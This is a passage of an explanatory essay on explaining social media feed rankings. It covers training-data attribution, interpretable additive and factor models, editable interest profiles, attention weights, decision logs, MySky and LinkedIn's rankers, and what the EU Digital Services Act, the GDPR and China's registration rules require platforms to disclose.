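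An engineer can use these regressions to judge whether a log is probably too sparse for a certain kind of recommender, but not to explain why someone saw the flood video.

### Tracing a prediction back to training records

Training-data attribution explains an individual prediction by how it would change if certain records had been missing from the training data. It requires a trained model, but the explanation is about the data. The direct method is to remove a record, retrain the model and compare the predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that repeating this for every record usually takes far too much computation.

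Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *CUPID* (2025), a paper about training robots, sets out the derivation. Suppose a model has learned parameters *θ̂* by minimising its average error on *n* records. We give one record *z* a tiny amount of extra weight and calculate how fast the best parameters move. Removing the record means changing its weight by −1/*n*, so the estimated change in a prediction *f* is

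$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last term, ∇*ℓ*, measures how the error on record *z* changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average error curves around *θ̂*, and its inverse converts ∇*ℓ* into the shift that the record causes in the parameters. The first gradient, ∇*f*, converts that shift into a change in the prediction.

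For a simple case, suppose the model's only parameter is the click rate of one post, learned from 1,000 showings with 100 clicks. The prediction is 0.1. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, *H* is 1 and removing a click gives

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{1000}(0.1-1)=-0.0009$$

The estimate is therefore 0.0991. Removing the click and recalculating gives 99/999, which rounds to 0.0991. With only ten showings and one click, the formula gives 0.01, but the true answer is 0. The approximation works well when each record is a small part of the data.

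The formula also assumes that training has settled at a well-defined minimum, which is often untrue of neural networks. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) cites work by Basu and colleagues that found serious difficulties in applying influence functions to deep models. The paper also describes several practical uses, including finding mislabelled records. One recommender method, IF4URec, uses influence estimates to reweight training records and so correct for bias, which improved its recommendations. An engineer can check for such an improvement by testing the new model, even if some of the estimates were wrong.

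The evidence for using influence functions to explain recommendations to users is less encouraging. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, ACCENT, which relies on influence functions, changed far fewer recommendations than LXR did. However, the test ran an existing model on shortened histories, so it doesn't directly measure how well influence functions predict the effect of retraining.

Attribution scores can also vary when the data is the same, because training involves chance, such as the order in which the model receives the records. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) mentions research that therefore treats each score as a random quantity instead of a single number. Where several parties supply the data, some may try to inflate their own scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) finds that researchers have rarely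 considered this. Such inflation would matter if a platform paid authors according to how much their posts had contributed to its model.

### Privacy, scale and the choice of model

A feed's training data are mostly records of other people's behaviour, so faithfully identifying the records behind a prediction could expose strangers. Removing names may not be enough, because a long viewing history can be unique to one person. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether anyone could identify individuals, directly or by combining the data with other sources, and whether the data reveal sensitive details such as health or political opinions. For a large engagement log, the answer to both is probably yes. A platform could reduce the risk by attributing a prediction to a large group, such as everyone in the town who watched the flood video.

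Privacy law also limits what data a platform may keep and use. *Legal but Unfair* (Bufi, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) notes that the effect of this data minimisation on recommenders is largely unclear. *Less Data, More Questions*, by the same team, reports that several ways of minimising data improve fairness between groups of users. A datasheet that described only the full log would miss this effect, so datasheets should also list what the platform deleted before training.

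Groups are also more practical than single records because removing one interaction from a log of billions usually changes almost nothing, since the model can learn the same thing from many others. The calculation is also enormous. With 64 numbers for each of a million users, the user embeddings alone contain 64 million parameters, so *H* would have about 4 quadrillion entries. Software can avoid writing out the whole matrix, but *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* still describes the calculation as infeasible for large datasets, even with methods designed to speed it up.

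The data alone doesn't determine what a model learns, because different training procedures can produce different predictions from the same records. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats a model's output as a function of the weights on its training records, but only for a fixed training procedure, which includes the model's architecture and how fast it learns. With the other properties held constant, the MovieLens regressions linked denser data to lower accuracy for BPR and higher accuracy for non-negative matrix factorization, although both recommenders had trained on the same 600 samples.

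Overlapping inputs cause the same uncertainty about individual predictions. Suppose nearly everyone who watched the flood video to the end lived in the town and also followed its local newspaper. A model could rely on either fact and predict equally well for almost all of these people, but the choice would affect its prediction for someone who has moved away and still follows the paper. An engineer who wants the model to ignore location has to design it to do so.

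## What can be made understandable during training?

Engineers choose a ranking model's structure before training it, and some structures produce a calculation that people can read. They also choose what the model should predict and how to judge whether a new version is better. The finished model doesn't contain the reasons for these choices, so explaining the choices requires a written record.

### A score made of curves

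An additive ranking model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, built such models at Google, using a small separate neural network to learn each curve. The score of a post is

$$S=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

For a feed, *x*<sub>1</sub> might be the post's age and *x*<sub>2</sub> the number of times the user has liked the author's posts. Each function takes only one input, so an engineer can plot it and read off exactly how much an age of five hours adds to the score. The model uses only these curves, so the charts are completely faithful to it.

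Facts about the user need different treatment. A curve for the user's country would add the same amount to every post in that user's feed and leave the order unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues therefore let such facts decide how much each of the other curves counts:

$$S=\sum_j w_j(q)\,f_j(x_j)$$

Here *q* is the information that is the same for the whole list, such as the user's country or language, and *w*<sub>j</sub>(*q*) is the weight of curve *j* given that information. Suppose the flood video scores 0.9 for freshness and 0.2 for closeness to the author, and the cake photo scores 0.3 and 0.7. If a user opens the app from a news alert, the weights are 0.7 for freshness and 0.3 for closeness, so the flood video leads by 0.69 to 0.42. Freshness adds 0.42 to the video's lead and closeness subtracts 0.15, which accounts for the full difference of 0.27. For a user whose weights are 0.2 and 0.8,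 the cake photo leads by 0.62 to 0.34.

The drawback of separate curves is that they can't represent combinations of inputs. If people watch long videos from friends but not from strangers, no curve for length alone can capture that. Zhuang and colleagues measured the resulting loss in ranking quality on a Microsoft collection of search results with 136 numerical inputs per document. The score below is 100 when the top five results are in the best possible order.

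| Ranker | Score |
|---|---|
| Additive model, with each curve simplified to five straight lines | 41.90 |
| Additive model | 43.29 |
| Ordinary neural network | 45.38 |
| Neural network that also uses the curves' outputs | 46.26 |

The readable model scored about 2 points, or 5%, lower than the ordinary network. The last row suggests that the readable model had learned something the network had not, although the combined model is no longer readable. Zhuang and colleagues made this comparison on only one dataset.

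People can also misjudge which inputs are important, even if they read every curve correctly. When Zhuang and colleagues trained an additive model to predict each document's grade instead of the order of the list, an input whose curve had a large range didn't necessarily matter much to the ranking.

### Rudin's argument and the inputs of a feed

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for building readable models from the start wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail or parole. An explanation that agreed with a black-box model in every case would be equivalent to the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and its readers can't tell which.

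Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Engineers who can read a model can also find and correct mistakes in their data. If many different models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

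Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations applies to feeds too, as the deletion tests on film recommenders showed. Her claim about accuracy is harder to apply to them, because a feed's inputs are text, video and histories of hundreds of actions. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless. Turning a video into meaningful inputs, such as its topic or whether someone in it is shouting, usually takes another trained model that nobody can understand. Twitter's old system did look up about 6,000 features per post, but nobody could understand 6,000 curves, even if they were perfectly faithful.

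Readable inputs also take more computing power. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes an experimental ranker in which a language model received posts as text and predicted whether a member would click. Each post took hundreds of tokens, the word fragments the model processes, so one member's history took tens of thousands. LinkedIn's later ranker uses two embeddings for each past post, one for the post and one for the member's reaction. The text version would have made only the inputs readable, since nobody could read the language model's calculation.

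Feeds also differ from bail decisions in that one badly chosen video wastes only a few seconds of a user's time. The more serious harms build up over millions of rankings, and a readable formula may not reveal them. Facebook's 2018 decision to favour interaction between friends and family was easy to understand, but it still gave more reach to posts that provoked outrage.

Rudin's argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of a feed that combine a few named numbers, such as the weighted sum of predicted reactions, and much less convincing for the model that predicts those reactions.

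### Factors with names

Matrix factorization describes users and items by hidden attributes without labels. Engineers can instead fix some of the labels in advance. Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues did this in 2014 with what they called explicit factor models, which take product attributes, such as a phone's battery, from customers' reviews. In simplified form, the score is

$$S(u,p)=\sum_k a_{uk}\,b_{pk}+\sum_j h_{uj}\,g_{pj}$$

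In the left-hand sum, *a*<sub>uk</sub> is how much user *u* cares about the named attribute *k*, and *b*<sub>pk</sub> is how strongly item *p* has it. The right-hand sum does the same with hidden factors. If a user's interest in local news is 0.9 and the flood video's value for local news is 0.8, that attribute contributes 0.72 to the score. If the hidden factors contribute 0.30, "because you follow local news" explains most of the score. If they contribute 3, that explanation is still true but covers less than a fifth of the score.

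Zhang and colleagues reported better accuracy than competing methods in their offline tests, so using named attributes didn't appear to reduce accuracy. But they also kept the hidden factors, which can capture whatever the named attributes miss. A feed would need another source of attributes, because people rarely review posts. A classifier could label each post's topics, but its mistakes would then affect both the ranking and the explanation.

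### Profiles that users can edit

A recommender can also use a written description of each user. A language model summarises the user's history, the recommender works from that summary, and the user can read and correct it. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a claim by Ramos and colleagues that predictions based on such profiles can be at least as accurate as those based on the raw reviews they summarise. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found accuracy comparable to that of existing systems, and sometimes better.

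Most of these profiles depend on written reviews or descriptions. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, made them from clothing photographs, film trailers and music clips, which are closer to the data available to a video feed. One model described each item in words, and another summarised the descriptions of everything a user had chosen. A third turned the summary into 1,024 numbers, which a conventional recommender used to score items. To test whether editing a profile changed the recommendations, they used a language model to add or remove one concept, then checked whether matching items became more or less common.

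Öncel and colleagues report accuracy competitive with ordinary recommenders. However, the user can read only the summary, not the 1,024 numbers or the scoring. To improve accuracy for a user with a known history, the system can also replace the text with an embedding made directly from that history. This option weakens the explanation because the system would no longer be using the profile on the user's screen.

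People may also recognise themselves in a profile that doesn't work especially well. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a music study that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it performed.

Meta uses a readable user profile alongside its ranking models. In October, *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) described the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm, the list of interests that users can edit. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity. The software then searches the user's history for actions that support each interest and drops interests with too little support. It stores the user's own additions and removals separately, so later guesses can't undo them.

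In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. That figure doesn't measure how many interests the list leaves out. In an offline test, about 81% of the first ten interests that Meta's language model proposed matched interests users had confirmed or supplied. But its combined score for correctness and coverage was 0.40, which implies that the ten covered roughly a quarter of the interests on users' own lists.

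The best evidence that editing the list affects the feed comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users. They measured the share of newly added interests that brought a matching video the same day. Removing the ranking boost for new interests lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points, removing reserved places near the top by 11.1, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos by 13.7. The size of each drop depends on the order in which they removed the parts.

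They don't claim that the list shows everything the system has learned about a user. The usual ranking models still operate, so a video can match a listed interest but reach the feed for another reason. If those models find a sourdough video through people with similar histories, "because you're interested in baking" would be a plausible explanation but perhaps not a faithful one. The system records where a video came from separately from which interest it matches, so Instagram could base its explanations on the source.

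### Training a model together with its explanation

Engineers can also keep a complex model and train it to stay close to a simple one. Acun and Nasraoui (2025), in *Pre Hoc and Co Hoc Explainability*, proposed this in response to two criticisms of post-hoc explanations: the simple imitation may be inaccurate, and computing it takes time at every prediction. In their pre hoc framework, engineers first build a readable model and then penalise the complex one during training for disagreeing with it. In the co hoc framework, they train both models together. The general form of such a training target is

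$$L=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{disagreement}$$

where *λ* sets how much agreement matters. Suppose that, for one post, the data favour a prediction of 0.12 and the readable model predicts 0.08. If the target squares both distances, a *λ* of 1 gives a prediction of 0.10, and a *λ* of 3 gives 0.09. The readable model is then only 0.01 away from the complex one, but the complex one has moved 0.03 away from the best estimate.

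The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well the readable model predicts. If it predicts almost as well as the complex model, making the two agree reduces accuracy only slightly, but then a platform could use the readable model instead, as Rudin would recommend. If it doesn't, engineers have to accept either worse predictions or a less faithful explanation. The readable model also needs inputs that people can understand, so this approach doesn't solve the problem of video and long histories.

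### Can attention weights serve as an explanation?

Transformers, including X's Phoenix and LinkedIn's ranker, appear to contain an explanation already. When such a model processes a user's history, it gives each past action an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average what the actions contribute:

$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here *α*<sub>i</sub> is the weight on action *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> is its contribution, which is a list of numbers but is treated as a single number in this example. An explanation that shows the user the actions with the largest weights can change even when the result does not. Suppose two posts about a marathon each contribute 0.2 and a cooking post contributes −0.1, with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The result is 0.11. If the two marathon posts exchange weights, the result is still 0.11, but the explanation now names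 a different post.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in trained language-processing models often agreed poorly with measures of word importance based on gradients or on deleting words. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights for one prediction at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged, whereas a real model has to learn weights that work for every input. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. They also found that equal weights for every word worked just as well on some tasks, so attention couldn't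 have explained much there. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or the only faithful one.

Attention weights in ranking models are also hard to interpret because a transformer has several layers. After the first layer, the position that started as one past like also holds information from other actions, so a large weight on that position in a later layer may have little to do with the like itself. Attention weights can help an engineer decide which likes to delete in a test, but the test provides better evidence.

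### Recording why the model is the way it is

None of these structures would explain why the cake photo overtook the flood video when the weight of a reply fell from 10 to 5. Somebody decided to lower the weight, presumably for a reason and after a test.

Stray, in *Show me the algorithm*, reports a suggestion for recording such decisions. Stray had asked a workshop of people from industry, universities and civil society what they would want to know about recommender systems if secrecy and privacy were no obstacle. A participant from a platform wanted "essentially court proceedings of the things we do", meaning a record of what staff were looking at and doing when they made a decision. Platforms already keep internal change logs, and courts have to justify their decisions as well as announce them. An entry for the reply weight might look like this, with invented details:

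| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | A predicted reply counts 5 instead of 10 |
| Reason | In surveys, users often said they regretted reading long arguments |
| Rejected alternative | Predicting angry replies separately, because the classifier made too many mistakes |
| Test | 1% of users for eight weeks |
| Result | Time spent fell by 0.3%, and 2% more users called their feed worthwhile |
| Decision | The head of ranking approved the change and will review it in six months |

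An author whose posts lost reach after the change could learn more from this table than from any analysis of embeddings. The length of the test matters because effects can reverse over time, as they did with Facebook's extra notifications. The entry also shows that the company accepted a small drop in time spent, which is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement.

Companies already publish parts of such records. *Connected Content Retriever* (Tang, 2026) reports that a new model for choosing candidates raised the time LinkedIn members spent on content by 2.5%. This shows that LinkedIn treats time spent as a measure of success, but not which other measures, if any, got worse.

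An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a shorter public document called a Feed Card, modelled on the window sticker of a new car. It lists where a feed's posts come from, the kinds of features the ranking uses and what the system tries to maximise. The essay also argues that companies should make clear when their systems change. A card would be easier to read than a log, but a log could include individual interventions that an explanation of the ranking model would not reveal. The essay cites leaked TikTok documents about one example, "heating", in which staff boost chosen videos until they reach a certain number of views.

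Stray acknowledges that under the workshop proposal, people who have to document certain decisions will have an incentive to make them elsewhere. Staff could also write down a respectable reason in place of the real one. Some platforms let software tune the action weights, so there may be no human reasoning to record beyond the choice of goal. A useful log would therefore include the test results, which an auditor with access could check against the company's data.

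### MySky

MySky is an attempt at a working feed whose design users can see and change. Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, presented it in September 2026. It runs on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply feeds. Stray (2026) reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that more than 60,000 people used it daily.

The system's settings panel shows its stages in order. In a screenshot that DiResta and Kramer published, 30% of the posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% were liked by those accounts, 25% come from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% are popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The system then scores each post for predicted engagement and constructiveness, which count equally by default, and applies penalties for repeated authors and topics.

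Users can reverse the order of two posts by changing those two weights, whereas on X only the company can change the weights. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows which source supplied a post and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. As with the additive model, this explanation has the advantage of showing how the system actually calculates the score.

But the panel can't show why the system predicted high engagement for a particular post. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray, that prediction comes from a standard two-tower model. One neural network produces an embedding of the user, another produces an embedding of the post, and the model compares the two. Stray writes that "nothing is opaque or locked in", which is true of the weights but not of these embeddings. The panel also can't show why millions of other posts never became candidates.

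However, outsiders can investigate MySky's predictions more easily than X's. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) says that the open-source release includes MySky's engagement models. With the trained parameters, a researcher could delete a like from a user's history and rerun the actual model. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, so MySky also offers developers access to its own servers. Stray invites other platforms to copy the design.

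Many users will probably never use the controls. In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Princeton University researchers had 15 Bluesky users build their own feeds with a tool called Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed being able to do this but said building a feed from scratch took considerable effort. People who leave MySky as it is get an equal weighting of engagement and constructiveness that someone else chose, and they need to know the reasons for it as much as they need the slider.

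### LinkedIn's larger models

LinkedIn has moved towards larger learned models with fewer separate parts. Its feed used to draw on several sources, including a chronological index of the member's network, trending topics in the member's region and posts from particular industries. VentureBeat reported in *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* that maintaining them all became very expensive, and that the company replaced them with one system based on a language model. A post from the regional source had a true and simple explanation, "trending in your region", but there is no such explanation for a post that the new system finds because two embeddings are similar.

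The system still starts from readable text. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes turning information about members into prompts, which a language model then turns into embeddings. Profile Relevance, the model that LinkedIn explained in November 2026, does this to find posts from people a member doesn't follow. Hutchinson quotes the engineer Shiyong Lin as saying that the model measures how well a post matches a member's topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education.

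A member could understand all seven, and LinkedIn could show each member the text it uses about them. But a fact in the prompt doesn't necessarily affect the embedding. The 2025 paper includes techniques for making sure that important information does, which suggests that it doesn't always. To give a faithful explanation, LinkedIn would have to change "nurse" to "teacher" in the prompt, run the search again and report which posts disappeared.

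Tang's results help explain why companies accept this loss of clarity. LinkedIn moved an early ranking stage to faster chips so it could use a model with 50 times as many parameters. This raised time spent by 2.5%, which Tang describes as a much larger gain than usual. Time spent and ranking accuracy are different measures, but a company that considers 2.5% a large gain is unlikely to give up 5% of its accuracy for a model that people can read.

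MakhanaMornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026) describes one simple rule in Profile Relevance, which recommends only posts that an unconnected member has already liked, commented on or shared. If a post has had no such reaction, its author can know exactly why Profile Relevance didn't recommend it. Otherwise, the reason lies in the embeddings or in a later stage of the ranking.

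## What do laws ask platforms to explain, and can it be done?

LinkedIn decided for itself how much to explain about Profile Relevance. In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* (DSA; Council of the EU, 2022) sets a legal minimum. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation to address the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The DSA contains several duties that affect feeds.

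| Article | What the platform must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give reasons when it removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules | The post's author |
| 27 | Describe the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options for changing them | Everyone |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service creates, and reduce them | The regulator, and the public in edited form |
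| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The regulator, and the public in edited form |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Users |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers, and explain its algorithms to regulators on request | Regulators and those researchers |

Article 27 exempts small companies. Articles 34 to 40 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services.

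### The main parameters

In Article 27, a parameter is a criterion such as "accounts you follow", not one of the learned numbers inside a model. Platforms must set out the main parameters in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, this description must explain why the system suggests certain information, name the most significant criteria, and give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.

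The duty covers the whole recommender system, so a full explanation would include retrieval and reordering as well as the ranking model. But a platform could write, for example, "We choose posts using your activity, information about each post, and its popularity. Your activity matters most because it best predicts what will interest you." This arguably contains everything on Article 27's list, and it would be true of almost any large platform. The text could stay the same even if staff halved the weight of a reply and the cake photo overtook the flood video.

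A platform that wanted to tell people more could measure how much each criterion matters. Engineers could take 10,000 real feed requests, swap one kind of input at random between users, rerun every stage, and count how many of the first 20 posts change. This is a version of permutation importance. If swapping viewing histories replaced 14 of the 20 posts and swapping towns replaced one, the platform could publish both numbers and update them after each major change. But if people's viewing histories reveal where they live, swapping towns alone would change little, even in a feed that depended heavily on location.

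Verfassungsblog (2023) called Article 27 "some progress", since platforms had published so little about their recommendations. More detail wouldn't necessarily help most readers. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that technical documentation of machine-learning systems is often hard to understand on its own.

Article 27 also doesn't require a platform to explain why a particular user saw a particular post. TikTok's terms could describe its system accurately while the app cited comments as the reason for showing a video to someone who had never commented.

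Article 17 entitles authors to more specific information, but only in some cases. If a moderation filter demotes the flood video for breaking TikTok's rules, TikTok must tell the author why. It doesn't have to explain a low ranking that results from the model predicting that few people will watch the video, even if the video loses just as many viewers.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 can lead to a feed that needs hardly any explanation, although it doesn't require platforms to give one. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. An unofficial compliance guide, *Recommender systems*, lists chronological order, random selection and ranking by overall popularity as acceptable alternatives to profiling. "You follow this account, and this is its newest post" fully explains why a chronological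 feed shows a post.

Article 27 requires platforms to let users choose among the available options directly from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear, because a platform could otherwise offer a feed without profiling but make it tiresome to use. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on this point in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but the apps returned people to the profiled feed after they closed the app or opened another section. The court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed and make the option easier to find. Meta said it would appeal.

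Article 38 sets no standard for how good the alternative feed must be. An app that mainly shows videos from strangers, such as TikTok, could fill that feed with whatever is popular in the country, and few people might use it for long.

### Risk reports and what counts as evidence

Articles 34 and 35 address the effects of the whole system. Very large platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks", according to the text in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). These include risks to elections, children and mental well-being. Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year and consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk. Their countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

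The most important test so far is the case against TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had probably violated both articles. The Commission was concerned about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. TikTok can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

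TikTok had already described this risk in its 2025 report, but *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how little readers could learn from the description. TikTok grouped repeated exposure with excessive use and dangerous challenges in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks". It rated the category only as a whole, giving it medium-high severity, "likely" probability, and medium risk after countermeasures. Readers could not tell from this how often the feed showed similar videos in a row.

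The main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of videos that are harmless individually but may cause problems when repeated. TikTok didn't say how much repetition it tolerates. It cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence for its medium rating. Isola points out that dispersion acts on videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works.

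Suppose an account watches one sad video to the end, and 60 of its next 200 videos are on the same theme. With dispersion switched on, that number might fall to 20 or only to 58, yet the number of removed videos could be the same in both cases. A better test would be to run matched accounts with and without dispersion and count the videos on that theme, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with the "Not Interested" button. Isola also criticises TikTok for measuring its user controls by how many people adopt them instead of by how they change the feed.

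The Commission took the more direct approach. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose legal videos that followed TikTok's rules. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That fits the earlier findings about feeds, since a tester can observe the sequence of videos people receive, which is what the Commission was asking about.

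Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues found that the button works, but tested it over only a few hundred videos, so both findings may be right. Outsiders can't easily compare the two findings because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

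The Commission has also issued preliminary findings on addictive design under Articles 34 and 35, against TikTok in February and against Facebook and Instagram in July. A TikTok spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the findings against the company were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*The EU wants to label addictive design a systemic risk*). The July findings cited personalised recommendations among other features (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the DSA neither bans addictive design nor defines it. Platforms therefore have some reason to complain that they can't know in advance what counts as an adequate assessment.

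Annual reporting also doesn't guarantee change. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a December case about scam advertisements, the Commission said the risk had stayed largely the same over Meta's first four yearly reports.

The yearly audit under Article 37 is supposed to catch weak assessments. Auditors are entitled to the data they need, and with access to the live system they could rerun real feed requests, which outsiders would have to do to verify X's published code. But an audit can also consist mostly of checking that a document exists and that staff followed the procedure it describes. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok's dispersion models were running would have been correct but still missed the Commission's objection.

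### Data access and the fine on X

Article 40 lets regulators demand data from platforms and require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers who meet certain conditions get data that is already public on the platform.

The last of these rights was involved in the Commission's first DSA fine, the €120 million it imposed on X on 5 December 2025. People sometimes cite the fine as a punishment for X's algorithm, but none of its three grounds concerned how X ranks posts. According to ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA*, a summary by the Dutch regulator, they were:

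- the misleading blue checkmark, which Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, says exposed users to scams and impersonation because anyone could pay for it;
- an archive of advertisements that wasn't transparent enough;
- inadequate access to public data for researchers.

On the third ground, the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles. A platform can comply with a data-access law on paper in this way, by providing an application form that rarely leads to any data.

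The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, as reported in Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision against it. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

The Commission is examining X's ranking in a different case, an investigation it opened in 2023 and extended in January 2026 to cover the risks of X's new recommender system. At the same time, it began investigating sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok, and that investigation has attracted more attention. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should enforce the ones it has.

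The shopping site Temu was the second company to receive a large fine, €200 million over illegal products. Under its action plan, Temu will examine whether its recommender systems help illegal goods to spread and will use "reliable metrics" to test its countermeasures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Isola found that TikTok's report lacked metrics of that kind.

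The most useful part of Article 40 for researchers may be access to the results of tests that platforms have already run. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Researchers could not have learned this by analyzing the ranking model, because the information was in the experiment's records.

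It is less clear what happens after researchers find something. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* examines how their evidence could affect a platform's legal duty to reduce a risk. If a platform could ignore that evidence, better access would lead to more papers but no changes to feeds.

### Does the right to an explanation reach feeds?

EU data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that means (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated them a poor risk.

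The court held that the person was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

This suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "without your like of A, you would not have seen this". The ruling also requires the explanation to describe the method actually used, in terms the person can follow. SHAP values alone would probably not satisfy the ruling, because they don't show how different data would have changed the outcome.

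The ruling mostly doesn't apply to feeds, however. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a contract can qualify, but placing a cake photo above a flood video almost certainly doesn't. The GDPR requires this information "at least" for such decisions, which leaves some room to argue that the requirement also covers other profiling, but a user asking why they saw one post would have a weak case.

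A creator whose work depends on reaching people has a stronger claim to an explanation than a viewer does. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court treated X's temporary demotion of a user's account as a significant automated decision, partly because the user relied on the account professionally, and ordered X to provide information about it. If other courts agree, creators may have a right to explanations that their viewers don't have. A demotion is also easier to explain than a low prediction, because somebody wrote the rule that triggered it and the system can record when that rule is applied.

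### China's filings and American state laws

China has required some platforms to register their algorithms since March 2022. The rules, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies, apply to recommendation services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a provider must file its name, field of use and type of algorithm, along with a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Providers must also tell users about the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and to select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them.

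In August 2022, the regulator published short descriptions of 30 registered algorithms, including one used by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The descriptions were too short to contain much more than an Article 27 statement. The government can learn far more than the public because it has the filings and can inspect companies. The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream" values, so registration can help officials control what people see as well as find harmful designs.

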